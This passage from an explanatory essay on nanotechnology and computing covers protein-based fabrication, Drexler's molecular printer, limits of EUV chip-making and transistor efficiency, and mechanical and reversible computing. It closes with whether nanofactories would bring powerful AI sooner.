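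In *Universal Fabricators Programme Thesis*, the programme's director, Jayapurna, argues that AI has largely solved predicting a single protein's shape, and that the difficulty now is getting trillions of proteins to organise themselves. Large assemblies get stuck in arrangements that are nearly as stable as the right one. Jayapurna proposes using magnetic fields, light, sound and flowing liquid to keep wrong bonds at the growing edge easier to break than right ones.

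The minimum targets are modest by Drexler's standards. The teams should control features of 10 nm across a structure a centimetre wide, and keep the boundary between protein and mineral smooth to within 10 nm, or about 30 gold atoms, with 1 nm as a stretch goal. They should also produce more than a gram of solid material or 10 metres of fibre a month. The thesis does not yet set a numerical limit on defects in the protein structure.

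Success would be valuable, but it would not be atomically precise manufacturing, because the protein acts as a mould or a seed and the mineral's atoms arrange themselves. The same is true of DNA structures that researchers coat with silica or titanium dioxide. In 2024 Gregor Posnjak and colleagues made a crystal of folded DNA, with a pattern that repeats every 170 nm, and coated it with titanium dioxide. The result was stiff and dry, but they did not control the position of each titanium atom.

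### From soft to stiff

Drexler's current plan starts with a molecular 3D printer that works in water. *Integrated nanosystems for directed assembly of diverse atomically precise building blocks* (Drexler, 2015) describes a box of protein or DNA, 50 to 100 nm across, that would assemble itself. Inside, a tool moves over a platform in three directions. It touches a chosen site and makes it reactive, and a building block about 1 nm wide drifts in from the water and bonds there, so the tool never has to pick anything up. The operator then washes in the next kind of block.

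Coloured light drives the tool. The sliding parts rest in a row of shallow energy dips, and light-sensitive molecules change shape to move the dips along. Each molecule contributes only about kT of energy, so hundreds have to act together. Every box in the liquid would receive the same light and blocks, so they would all build the same object.

Drexler calculates that a stiffness of 0.25 N/m would be enough, with the chance of finding the tool a full nanometre off target below one in 10^14. This test is lenient, because if anything past the halfway point to the next site counts as a miss, the rate at the same stiffness is about one in 20,000. The box would then need to be four times stiffer to match Drexler's error rate. Which test applies depends on how close the tool must come to activate a site, and only an experiment with a real tool can determine that.

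Drexler tentatively suggests that a gram of boxes might make a gram of product a day. A box 100 nm wide weighs about as much as a million blocks, so it would have to add about a million blocks a day. If the operator changes the blocks every ten seconds, the tool has to activate about 120 sites between changes. This looks possible if the motors take a thousand steps a second, as Drexler hopes, but nobody has built one.

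Later machines would use smaller blocks, denser bonding and stiffer materials. Halving the distance between sites quadruples the required stiffness. By the stricter test, sites 1 nm apart require about 1 N/m, and sites 0.25 nm apart, as in a crystal, require about 17 N/m. A protein arm would have to be over 5 micrometres long to be that stiff, which is longer than a typical bacterium, so making the machine bigger is a poor substitute for using a stiffer material.

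At some point the machines also have to stop working in water, where random motion brings parts to them and turns the parts the right way. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), Drexler recommended keeping the liquid for as long as possible. An intermediate machine could position a part mechanically and rely on random motion to orient it. He had not written much about the move from wet to dry conditions, although Jones had long doubted that soft machines could lead to hard ones.

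Nobody has shown a soft machine building a stiff, dry structure by positional control. Zhou's robot positions its parts, but they are soft. ARIA's teams want to make hard materials, but the atoms will arrange themselves. The microscope experiments place carbon on a hard, dry crystal, but with an instrument far too large to make in a test tube. A useful first demonstration could be much simpler than Drexler's printer. A DNA or protein machine could place and bond a few dozen small blocks in a chosen pattern to make a part measurably stiffer than its own arm.

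## How far can today's chip-making be pushed for AI?

The computers that train and run AI already depend on industrial nanotechnology. Their chips contain hundreds of billions of transistors (electrical switches), which chipmakers build without placing atoms individually. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the leading AI chips. The best available estimate is that chips built this way could still become 100 to 200 times more energy-efficient, though the uncertainty is large.

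### How an advanced chip is made

A transistor is a switch with a channel of silicon between two electrical contacts. A voltage on the gate beside the channel lets current flow, and removing the voltage stops it. An AI chip combines transistors into circuits that do a huge number of multiplications and additions at once.

Chipmakers print their finest patterns with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. A laser hits droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second, and the hot tin gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The light bounces off a patterned plate called a mask, and the mirrors shrink the pattern fourfold onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines.

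The narrowest line that an EUV machine can print in a dense pattern is about kλ/NA wide, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (the numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the mirrors collect, and k is a number that engineers can reduce to about 0.3. Most EUV machines have an NA of 0.33, which gives a line about 12 nm wide. Chipmakers can print finer patterns by exposing the same layer more than once. James explains in *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details* that TSMC did this for its 3 nm generation, which raised costs.

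Light controls the pattern on a chip, and atomic layer deposition controls the thickness of some of the most delicate films. To make a film of hafnium oxide, for example, a machine lets in a gas containing hafnium. The gas molecules bond to the surface until they cover it, then stop, because they do not bond to one another. The machine pumps out the leftover gas and lets in water vapour, which reacts with the attached molecules and prepares the surface for another round. Each round adds roughly a tenth of a nanometre.

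Making the newest transistors requires both carving material away and depositing it in thin layers. The chipmaker grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, cuts them into narrow strips, and etches away the silicon-germanium. This leaves a stack of thin silicon sheets, held at their ends with gaps between them. Atomic layer deposition then wraps each sheet in insulator and metal. The metal forms a gate on all sides of the sheet, which can shut off the current more completely than the three-sided gate of the previous design. TSMC began mass production of these transistors in late 2025 and planned to start expanding output at five factories in 2026, according to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026).

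Carbon nanotubes already play a small part in this process. *Industrial Adoption of Carbon Nanotubes* (Goerzen, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) describes a thin nanotube film that Mitsui Chemicals mass-produces to keep dust off EUV masks. The film lets through more than 94 per cent of the light and withstands the heat.

### What "2 nanometre" measures

Chip names such as "2 nm" no longer match any dimension and now indicate only the order of the generations. From 1992, the industry's roadmap named each generation after half the spacing of the tightest metal lines, which was once about the same as the length of a gate. Marketing departments then wanted more impressive numbers, according to EDACafe (2020).

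A smaller number in a process's name doesn't guarantee that its gates are closer together. *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* (WikiChip Fuse, 2023) reports that the gates in TSMC's first 3 nm process repeat every 45 nm. That is a tighter spacing than in Intel's 2 nm-class 18A.

Rubin, the newest AI chip from the American designer Nvidia, belongs to the 3 nm class and consists of two pieces of silicon of about 800 square millimetres each, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet*. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) reports that it has 336 billion transistors. On average, each transistor therefore takes up a square about 69 nm on a side, more than 500 times the area of a 3 nm square.

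The gains from each generation have also become modest. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips*, TSMC promises that its 2 nm process will fit 15 per cent more circuitry into the same area than an improved version of its 3 nm process, and use 25 to 30 per cent less power at the same speed. Under the old pattern known as Moore's law, the number of transistors in a given area roughly doubled with each generation.

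The Belgian research centre imec expects gate spacing to stop shrinking in 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*. Chipmakers would then have to stack one transistor on top of another. TSMC has already built a simple working circuit this way, with gates 48 nm apart, as Lammers reports in Semiconductor Digest.

### Where atoms already get in the way

By the mid-2000s, the insulator between a transistor's gate and channel was only about 1.2 nm thick. Electrons tunnel through a layer that thin, and each 0.2 nm removed increased the leakage current roughly tenfold. Intel switched to hafnium oxide in 2007, and other companies followed. A hafnium oxide layer can be thicker and still let the gate control the channel just as well, so fewer electrons tunnel through.

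Electrons can also leak along the channel when the transistor is supposed to be off. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) quotes a typical leak of about 10 billionths of an ampere per transistor. At 0.65 volts, Rubin's 336 billion transistors would then waste about 2,200 watts while idle, more than the 1,800 watts Nvidia gives for the whole chip. Most of them must therefore leak far less, or have their power switched off when idle. Designers have to keep managing leakage, but it doesn't account for most of the energy used.

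A transistor with a thinner channel is easier to shut off. Intel's researchers made transistors with gates 6 nm long and channels 3 nm thick, or about 22 layers of silicon atoms. But in channels thinner than 3 nm, electrons scattered off the surfaces so often that performance fell, Lammers reports.

Dopants, the atoms such as phosphorus or boron that chipmakers add to silicon to change how well it conducts, cause a different problem. At a common concentration of 10^18 atoms per cubic centimetre, a channel 20 nm on each side would contain only eight dopants on average. The number varies at random by about the square root of eight, or nearly three, so two transistors of the same design would switch at different voltages. Designers now leave the channel almost free of dopants. A channel the size of Intel's would contain either one stray dopant or none, and that one atom could still make a noticeable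 difference.

Wires also conduct less well as they shrink. Halving a wire's width and height quadruples its resistance, since a quarter as much metal carries the current. An electron in copper travels about 40 nm on average before it scatters, so in a wire 12 nm wide it keeps hitting the sides, which raises the resistance further. The copper also needs a lining to stop it from spreading into the insulator, and the lining hardly conducts.

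### How much energy one operation takes

Nvidia publishes the Rubin chip's maximum speeds for calculations with numbers of different lengths. Shorter numbers are less precise but need simpler circuits. Dividing the power by the speed gives the energy per operation, in picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule). Nvidia also says on its product page that a 100-megawatt data centre can run 40,000 of these chips, which is 2,500 watts per chip, including cooling, networking and everything else on the site.

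| Number format | Operations per second | Energy per operation, chip at 1,800 W | Energy per operation, whole site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 4 × 10^15 | 0.45 pJ | 0.63 pJ |
| 8-bit | 17.5 × 10^15 | 0.10 pJ | 0.14 pJ |
| 4-bit | 35 × 10^15 | 0.05 pJ | 0.07 pJ |

These figures are best cases, because real programs rarely keep a chip at full speed. The power figure used may also be too low. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* gives a rating of 2,300 watts, which would raise the chip-only figures by 28 per cent. Even so, 0.05 pJ is about 320,000 electronvolts, enough to break nearly 90,000 carbon–carbon bonds.

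Nvidia's H100 chip, from 2022, needed about 0.7 picojoules for a 16-bit operation and 0.35 for an 8-bit one. Nvidia's newer Rubin chip is 3.4 times as efficient at 8 bits but only 1.6 times as efficient at 16, presumably because Nvidia has devoted more of the chip to the shorter number formats that AI developers increasingly use. Epoch AI sees little or no room to go below 4 bits, so the gains from shortening formats are nearly exhausted.

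Fetching a number from memory can take much more energy than calculating with it. *RPU* (2026), a proposal for a new kind of AI processor, gives 3.44 pJ per bit for HBM3e, a recent version of the fast memory that sits beside AI chips. At that rate, fetching an 8-bit number would take about 27 pJ, as much energy as 270 operations on it. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a much higher figure, 1,300 to 2,600 pJ for 64 bits, but it comes from measurements on 45 nm chips.

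The chip must use each number it reads from memory many times to stay fully busy. Rubin can read 22 trillion bytes and do 17.5 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, so it will be partly idle unless it performs about 800 operations for every byte it reads. Training usually reaches this ratio because the chip applies the same numbers to a great deal of text at once. Answering a single user does not, because each stored number is used in only about two operations for each piece of text produced.

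Keeping a large model on the processor would avoid the problem, but there isn't enough room. TSMC reports that the densest on-chip memory in its 2 nm process holds about 38 million bits per square millimetre. A model with a trillion 4-bit numbers would fill more than 130 of the largest chips anyone can make. On-chip memory has also been slow to shrink. James found that the memory cells in TSMC's improved 3 nm process were no smaller than those of the 5 nm generation.

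### How much room is left

Ho and colleagues, at Epoch AI and MIT, estimated how efficient ordinary chips could ever become. They considered only CMOS, the standard technology, which throws away the energy stored in a switch or wire each time its state changes. Their model adds up two costs:

1. **Switching.** They assumed that flipping a transistor takes between 3 × 10^−20 and 10^−18 joules, and that one 4-bit operation flips between 30 and 3,000 transistors. The lower number comes from a bare multiplying circuit of about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at a time.
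2. **Wiring.** Charging and discharging a wire costs CV², where V is the voltage and C, the capacitance, measures how much charge the wire holds per volt. Capacitance per millimetre has barely changed as wires have shrunk. At 0.7 volts, each millimetre costs about 0.1 pJ, twice as much as a whole 4-bit operation on Rubin.

They drew values at random from these ranges many times. The median result was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, or about 0.0002 pJ each. If the energy per operation rises with the square of the number of bits, the limit for 16-bit operations is 2.9 × 10^14 per joule, about 200 times as efficient as the H100.

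By the same estimate, Rubin's energy efficiency could still improve about 240-fold at 4 bits and 130-fold at 16. The uncertainty is roughly a factor of five in either direction. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, uses a pessimistic limit of 1.6 × 10^14 operations per joule, which is only about eight times Rubin's efficiency at 4 bits.

The low end of the switching-energy range, 3 × 10^−20 joules, looks too low. It is only about seven times kT, so random heat would flip the switch about once in every 1,400 tries. If Rubin's transistors each switched a billion times a second, keeping errors to about one a second across the chip would take 47 kT, or 2 × 10^−19 joules. That is close to the middle of the range, so the central estimate passes this check. The wiring assumptions are harder to check. The model assumes an average wire length of only 12.5 to 190 nm, which suits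 a chip that rarely needs data from far away.

Epoch AI does not seem to have revised the estimate since 2023. *GATE* uses the same figure, as does Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*. The Forethought paper predicts much larger gains only from technology that approaches the Landauer limit, the minimum heat released by erasing a bit.

Epoch AI's overview gives two rates of improvement that do not agree. One is 40 per cent a year, which means doubling about every two years, and the other is doubling every 2.7 years. The remaining 240-fold improvement would take about 16 years at the faster rate and about 21 at the slower one, though progress would probably slow down well before the limit.

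### What might replace the silicon channel

Carbon nanotubes are about a nanometre wide, so a gate can easily control the current through them. In 2019 Gage Hills, Max Shulaker and colleagues at MIT built a 16-bit processor from more than 14,000 nanotube transistors, which ran a program that printed a greeting. In 2024 a team at Peking University made a small AI processor with 3,000 nanotube transistors. It recognised handwritten digits with up to 88 per cent accuracy, using 295 millionths of a watt. The team calculated that an 8-bit version, with features as coarse as those of silicon chips around 1999, would use about 1 pJ per operation. That is ten times as much energy as Rubin uses, but impressive for features that size.

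The main obstacle is that some nanotubes conduct like metals and never switch off. The Peking team reached a purity of 99.9999 per cent, but even with one nanotube per transistor, a chip with as many transistors as Rubin would contain about 336,000 metallic ones. The MIT team designed circuits that tolerate more of them. Goerzen and colleagues report that methods for growing a single type of nanotube still have low yields. A chipmaker would also have to lay billions of nanotubes parallel and evenly spaced.

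Molybdenum disulphide forms sheets three atoms thick. Their flat faces have no dangling bonds, so electrons can move through a sheet much thinner than a usable silicon channel. In 2025 a team at Fudan University built a 32-bit processor from 5,900 molybdenum disulphide transistors. It ran at 1,000 cycles a second, compared with 1.83 billion for the H100. The same year, a Penn State team built a simpler computer with about 2,000 transistors made from two such materials. It ran at 25,000 cycles a second.

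The lack of dangling bonds also makes these sheets hard to work with, because atomic layer deposition needs reactive spots where its first molecules can attach. Good electrical contacts are hard to make for similar reasons. The Fudan team got 99.77 per cent of its test inverters (pairs of transistors that turn a 1 into a 0) to work, but at that rate more than two million in every billion would fail. Imec's roadmap puts two-dimensional transistors in the 2040s, according to Wccftech's *Sub-1nm process node technology won't arrive till 2034*.

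Placing dopant atoms one at a time would directly address the random variation in their number. An operator uses an STM to remove a few hydrogen atoms from hydrogen-capped silicon, then lets in phosphine gas, which sticks only to the bare spot. Gentle heating leaves a phosphorus atom in the crystal, and the operator then covers it with more silicon. In 2012 Martin Fuechsle, Michelle Simmons and colleagues used this method to make a transistor that works through a single phosphorus atom. In 2025 Simmons's company, Silicon Quantum Computing, described a processor with 11 qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits.

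| Technology | Devices | Performance | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotubes, MIT 2019 | over 14,000 transistors | about a million cycles a second at most | metallic nanotubes |
| Nanotubes, Peking 2024 | 3,000 transistors | digit recognition, up to 88% correct | purity and alignment |
| Two-dimensional sheets, Fudan 2025 | 5,900 transistors | 1,000 cycles a second | defects, contacts, insulators |
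| Placed dopants, 2025 | 11 qubits | operations 99.1–99.99% accurate | slow writing, extreme cold |

The qubits work at a small fraction of a degree above absolute zero and suit quantum calculations, not the ordinary multiplications used in AI. The method is also too slow for making AI chips. A microscope placing one dopant atom a second would need more than 10,000 years to put one in each of Rubin's transistors.

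An electron beam can move atoms faster. Physics World's *Electron beams rearrange atoms in a 3D crystal* (2026) describes how researchers from MIT and Oak Ridge National Laboratory used one to nudge columns of chromium atoms into new positions inside a crystal. The STM expert Ludwig Bartels thought this went about ten times beyond what was possible before, but did not believe anyone would ever make computer chips this way.

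### Why none of this needs an assembler

Nanotubes and two-dimensional sheets grow from hot gases, and ordinary lithography turns them into circuits. Even the placed phosphorus atoms arrive as a gas and bond by themselves once the microscope has exposed the right spot. Researchers need purer materials, better contacts and faster patterning, and can pursue all three with improved versions of existing equipment.

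A working assembler could help with some of this, for example by making identical nanotubes and putting each one exactly where the design requires. But a chipmaker doesn't need perfect placement if sorting removes enough bad nanotubes and the circuit can tolerate the rest. Chips already include spare parts to replace faulty ones.

Reducing the energy used to move data doesn't require control over single atoms either. *RPU* proposes memory with less capacity and shorter internal wires, which would use 1.45 pJ per bit, less than half as much as HBM3e, but cost 1.81 times as much per gigabyte. Moving a bit through a memory chip takes about 0.2 pJ per millimetre, so shortening its path by 5 mm saves about 1 pJ. Engineers can do that by rearranging or stacking parts they already know how to make.

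## What could a computer built atom by atom do?

According to calculations, a computer built atom by atom could fit a whole processor into a cube 400 nm wide and use thousands of times less energy per operation than today's AI chips. In principle, it could use far less energy still if it avoided erasing information. The most efficient published design is estimated to achieve this further reduction, but the estimate covers only friction in the joints, not the mechanism that drives them.

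### Rods that block one another

Drexler designed a mechanical computer for his 1991 thesis and included it in *Nanosystems*. In this scheme, called rod logic, stiff rods slide back and forth inside a solid housing, and each rod's position stands for a 0 or a 1. Input rods cross output rods at right angles, with small knobs on both at each crossing. An input rod's knob either blocks the output rod's knob or leaves it clear. A spring then pulls on the output rod, which moves only if every crossing along it is clear. Each crossing, which Drexler called an interlock, does the job of a transistor but controls the motion of a rod instead of the flow of a current.

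If each of two input rods blocks the output when it is at 1, the output moves only when both inputs are 0. This is a NOR gate, and enough NOR gates can carry out any logical calculation.

*Nanosystems* works out an example processor, which *Nanomedicine, Volume I* summarises. The design has a million interlocks, 100,000 logic rods, 10,000 registers to hold data between steps, and a flywheel to store energy. It would run at about a billion cycles a second on about 60 billionths of a watt. Seen from above, it would cover about as much area as 34 transistors in Nvidia's Rubin chip.

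These figures come to 6 × 10^−17 joules per cycle. If the processor completed one instruction per cycle, Rubin would need about 7,500 times as much energy for one 16-bit operation, and an ordinary chip at its estimated limit would need about 60 times as much. The comparison is rough because Drexler's figure leaves out any memory outside the processor but includes the energy a general-purpose processor spends decoding instructions, which AI chips mostly avoid.

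Drexler chose rods because he could predict how a stiff rod would behave using ordinary mechanics, whereas the behaviour of electrons in a device a few atoms wide depends on quantum mechanics and on small details of the structure. He expected that electronic computers built with the same precision might be much faster, so his design is better read as a cautious estimate of what atomically precise computers could do than as a plan for the best one.

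### The least heat that erasing a bit can release

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must release heat whenever it erases information. A box containing a single gas molecule shows why. A removable wall divides the box in half, and the molecule's position represents a bit, with left for 0 and right for 1. Erasing the bit means putting the molecule on the left without first knowing where it is.

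To do this, pull out the wall and slowly push a piston in from the right until the molecule has only the left half. The molecule bounces off the piston with an average pressure of kT/V, where V is the volume it can move in. Adding up the work as the volume falls from V to V/2 gives:

W = ∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2

The molecule's temperature hasn't changed, so neither has its average energy, and all of this work must have left the box as heat. More generally, any device that goes from two equally likely states to one loses k ln 2 of entropy, and by the second law of thermodynamics, its surroundings must gain at least that much.

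At 300 K, the Landauer limit is 1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules per bit erased. This is 0.018 eV, about 0.5% of the energy of a carbon–carbon bond. Physicists have confirmed the limit in experiments.

| | Joules | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at 300 K | 2.9 × 10^−21 | 1 |
| A switch reliable enough for an ordinary AI chip | 2 × 10^−19 | about 70 |
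| 4-bit operation, estimated limit for ordinary chips | 2 × 10^−16 | about 70,000 |
| 4-bit operation on Rubin | 5 × 10^−14 | about 18 million |

Ordinary chips could not become 18 million times more efficient, because one arithmetic operation erases many bits. An AND gate gives 0 for three of its four input combinations, so nobody can work out the inputs from a 0. If a 4-bit operation erases 300 bits, it needs at least about 9 × 10^−19 joules, some 60,000 times less than Rubin uses. Making switches reliable and charging the wires between them take up most of that margin.

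### Computing without erasing

A reversible computer avoids the limit by keeping enough information to undo every step. One building block is the Fredkin gate, which has three inputs and three outputs. The first input passes through unchanged and determines whether the other two swap places. Running the gate a second time restores the original inputs, so the gate loses no information. If the third input is fixed at 0, one output matches that of an AND gate applied to the first two inputs.

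The other outputs are leftovers, and a long calculation would soon fill the memory with them. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that a computer can clear them by calculating the answer, copying it into blank memory, and then running the whole calculation backwards. *Molecular Electronics*, a review of computing with molecules, notes that a computer working this way has, in principle, no minimum heat output, provided that it runs slowly.

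Bennett's method roughly doubles the number of steps and needs extra memory, but having to run each operation slowly matters more. An ordinary chip connects a wire to its power supply suddenly, which wastes about as much energy as the wire stores. If the supply instead raises the voltage gradually over a time t, the waste is roughly (RC/t)CV², where R is the resistance, C the capacitance and V the voltage. Taking twice as long therefore halves the energy lost in each operation.

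Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the British company Vaire Computing, told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts energy fourfold. The fourfold cut applies to power, because the chip does half as many operations per second and each wastes half as much energy. Two slow chips would therefore do the work of one fast chip with half the electricity.

### Links and rotary joints

Drexler's allies Merkle, Freitas and colleagues later designed a mechanical computer with no sliding parts. Their *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (2018) replaced the rods in the original design with stiff bars joined by hinges. *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* (2021) explains that friction in the sleeves around the rods had caused most of the original design's energy losses.

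The basic part is a frame with two upright bars, hinged to a base below and to a crossbar above, so that it can lean to one side. A "lock" is two such frames joined by a link as long as their uprights. At first, either frame can lean. Once one does, the link leans with it and is no longer parallel to the other frame's uprights, so the other frame can't lean.

A "balance" is a bar with a lock at each end. When the clock pushes on the middle of the bar, the locked end stays still and the free end moves, so the positions of the locks determine where the push goes. Merkle and colleagues use locks and balances to construct every standard logic gate, an adder, a simple memory and a reversible Fredkin gate.

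Merkle, Freitas and colleagues had not built a working computer from their mechanical design at any scale, though it would also suit larger parts. They estimated that a silicon chip 2.8 cm square could hold the mechanical equivalent of 2,200 transistors, about as many as Intel's first processor had. In the molecular version, each joint turns on single carbon bonds, and one lock has 120,695 atoms and measures about 27 by 32 by 7 nm. That is nearly 400 times the volume of one of Drexler's interlocks, so the design gives up a lot of compactness to reduce friction. CBN Nano Technologies, the company that placed carbon dimers on silicon, holds a patent on the design, *Mechanical computing systems* (2020).

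In simulations, a joint loses about 2.4 × 10^−27 joules to friction per operation at 100 million cycles a second. A whole lock would lose about ten times as much. *Back to the Future* (2018) quotes an earlier figure from the same group, 3.9 × 10^−26 joules for a reversible gate, and calls this about 74,000 times more efficient than any possible irreversible computer. That ratio to the Landauer limit is correct, but a gate contains several locks, so the later simulations' friction figure implies a gain several times smaller.

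The simulation covered an isolated rotor turning in a housing. Merkle and colleagues acknowledge that attaching the rotor to other links, or placing other joints nearby, could change the friction. They also assume that the clock driving the gates recovers the energy it puts into moving them.

The result depends mostly on that last assumption. To check the forces, Merkle and colleagues assume that half of a lock's mass moves back and forth at up to 6.3 metres per second, which would give it a kinetic energy of 1.8 × 10^−20 joules, some 700,000 times the lock's friction loss. If the clock failed to recover just 1 per cent of this energy, each lock would waste about 1.8 × 10^−22 joules, only 16 times less than the Landauer limit. They call their estimate of the moving mass conservative, so the real loss might be lower.

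*Simulation of reversible molecular mechanical logic gates and circuits* (2022) raises the same problem. Real gates are neither perfectly rigid nor perfectly elastic, and they tend to lose a larger share of their energy at higher speeds. The paper suggests gates whose parts carry barely more kinetic energy than they would from heat alone. Running the locks ten times more slowly would have a similar effect, cutting their kinetic energy a hundredfold, to well below kT.

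Correcting errors also uses energy, because it means discarding the record of what went wrong. If one bit in a million came out wrong, removing the errors would take at least 6 × 10^−26 joules per bit, more than the calculated energy loss from friction in a whole gate.

### Reversible chips in 2025 and 2026

Electronic reversible computing has reached the stage of test chips. Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune in May that Vaire's first tests suggested its components could halve the electricity needed for many computations, including AI, though nobody outside the company had verified this. In August 2025, Vaire tested a complete chip, Ice River. It used about 30 per cent less energy than a conventional chip doing the same calculations, according to Science News' *Low power, high tech*.

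The two figures probably describe different parts of the chip. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives "energy-recovery factors" of 1.77 for a bank of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder. If these are ratios of conventional energy use to Ice River's, the savings are 44 and 29 per cent. The adder is more relevant because it does some computing.

Michael Frank built reversible test systems at MIT in the 1990s and later joined Vaire. He says in Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* that Ice River is the first chip to combine reversible logic with its own pendulum-like power supply. A chip needs both to reuse much energy. But Ice River is far from competing with Rubin. Vaire made it with a roughly decade-old 22 nm process, and Earley told eeNews Europe that the chip's logic was deliberately simple, just adders and shift registers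 (chains that pass bits along). Vaire designed its second chip to get closer to competitive speed and size.

Amir's *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (October 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that uses about five times the Landauer limit in energy to flip at −269°C. The limit is about 75 times lower at that temperature than at room temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator would use enough energy to cancel this advantage exactly, and real ones use more. The device is still impressive compared with an ordinary memory cell.

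### Would such a computer suit AI?

Matrix multiplication, the main calculation in AI, suits a reversible machine well. It consists mostly of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. If the machine keeps the two numbers, it can undo this step by subtracting their product. Only rounding and a few later steps have to lose information. A sum of 10,000 products takes about 20,000 operations, so discarding 20 bits at the end averages a thousandth of a bit per operation.

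Mechanical parts would also be fast enough to run a language model. The links would run about 18 times more slowly than Nvidia's H100, but many could work at once. Adding 10,000 numbers in pairs takes 14 rounds. Merkle and colleagues' 8-bit adder needs two clock cycles for each round, so the whole sum would take about 0.3 microseconds. Larger totals need wider adders, which might double that time. A language model that needed 400 such sums one after another could still produce several thousand pieces of text a second.

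Memory might be the greatest practical advantage, because designers could store a whole AI model beside the parts that calculate with it rather than in separate chips. Merkle and colleagues' shift register uses 12 locks to store a bit. At that size per bit, a model with a trillion 4-bit numbers would fit in about a third of a cubic millimetre.

Moving data over longer distances is harder. A push travels through diamond at the speed of sound, about 18 km a second, so crossing a centimetre would take more than 50 clock cycles. Designers would probably use electrical or optical links for anything further. An ordinary wire uses about 35 million times the Landauer limit to carry one bit one millimetre. *Molecular Electronics* reports a minimum of about kT for sending a bit over a noisy channel, though Landauer later disputed that this minimum applies to every kind of link. The large energy savings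 apply only while the data stays inside the mechanical part.

Heat limits how densely designers can pack these machines. One layer of Drexler's processors would give off about 37 watts per square centimetre, a third as much as Rubin, so three stacked layers would match it. A solid block of processors would produce about a megawatt per cubic centimetre, according to *Nanomedicine, Volume I*. Even the cooling system in *Nanosystems*, which nobody has built, could remove only a tenth of that, so most of the block would have to sit idle or run slowly.

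Link logic looks much better here. A cubic centimetre would hold about 1.7 × 10^17 locks, whose friction would produce only 0.4 watts. A 1 per cent loss in the clock would raise the total to about 3 kilowatts, which is difficult to cool but not absurd. If a 4-bit operation took a thousand lock movements, the block would still use nearly 300,000 times less energy per operation than Rubin. Link logic would therefore be a vast improvement even with a fairly poor clock, but it would no longer beat the Landauer limit by a factor of tens of thousands.

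The block would also contain faults. Even at Drexler's error rate of one in 10^15, about ten million of its locks would have an atom out of place. Ordinary chips have spare circuits to replace faulty ones, but in a mechanical computer a jammed lock can hold back everything on the same drive. Designers would have to divide the machine into small sections and disconnect the faulty ones.

### Energy, size and cost

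Using less energy would not by itself make AI computing much cheaper, because the chips cost much more than their electricity. Four years of electricity for one of Nvidia's Rubin chips costs about $6,000, assuming 7 cents per kilowatt-hour and 2,500 watts per chip, including its share of the data centre's power use. In 2024, Nvidia's chief executive put the price of the previous generation at $30,000 to $40,000 per chip. Running a reversible chip at half speed would save at most $3,000 of electricity but require a second chip to do the same work. Running chips more slowly makes sense only where electricity is scarce or chips are cheap.

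Small size helps mainly by shortening the distance between memory and the circuits that do arithmetic. Engineers can get some of this benefit by stacking ordinary chips, but they cannot come close to fitting a trillion numbers into a third of a cubic millimetre.

Cheap manufacture would matter most, and it doesn't depend on rods or reversible logic. A nanofactory that could make computers for a few dollars a kilogram would also lower the price of ordinary electronic designs and make it affordable to run many slow machines in place of a few fast ones. Frank predicted in 2003 that reversible nanocomputers would be thousands of times more cost-effective than conventional ones by mid-century, a forecast that depends on the hardware's manufacturing cost as well as its efficiency. *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* warns that the technology to build the mechanical versions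 may not exist for some decades.

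## Would nanotechnology bring powerful AI sooner?

In one sense, nanotechnology has already sped up AI, because chip-making is a form of nanotechnology and today's AI runs on chips. But computers built by a nanofactory would probably come too late to affect the first very capable AI systems, which are developing quickly on ordinary hardware. They could matter a great deal if the supply of ordinary computing stops growing before AI gets that far.

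### The old argument

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler noted that signals travel along nerves at less than 100 metres a second, and along wires about a million times faster. He concluded that an electronic device resembling a brain, with hardware built by assemblers, could think about a million times faster than a person, fitting a year of thought into half a minute.

The Foresight Institute thought AI and nanotechnology could each advance the other. It wanted AI that could design nanofactory products thousands of times faster than teams of human engineers, and it expected computers made in nanofactories to make such AI easier to build.

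In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (2003), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil took Drexler's side and expected "full-scale nanotechnology in the 2020s". The blog post *Kurzweil Can See the Future* (2014) quotes his more exact forecast of nanotechnology "around 2025" and "strong AI", meaning AI at least as capable as people, "around 2029". He also expected tiny robots to scan living brains from the inside, which would give AI designers something to copy.

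Kurzweil's date for nanotechnology has passed without a nanofactory, while his date for AI is yet to come and looks far more reasonable now than it did in 2003. He seems to have been wrong that nanotechnology would come first, and AI developers did not need the brain-scanning robots.

The argument wrongly assumed that powerful AI required exotic hardware. Kurzweil contrasted nanotube switches with brain cells, which signal to one another about 200 times a second, but Nvidia's H100, an ordinary silicon chip, switches about nine million times as fast as brain cells do. Fast switches were already available, but developers needed more of them at a price they could afford, and conventional factories eventually provided them.

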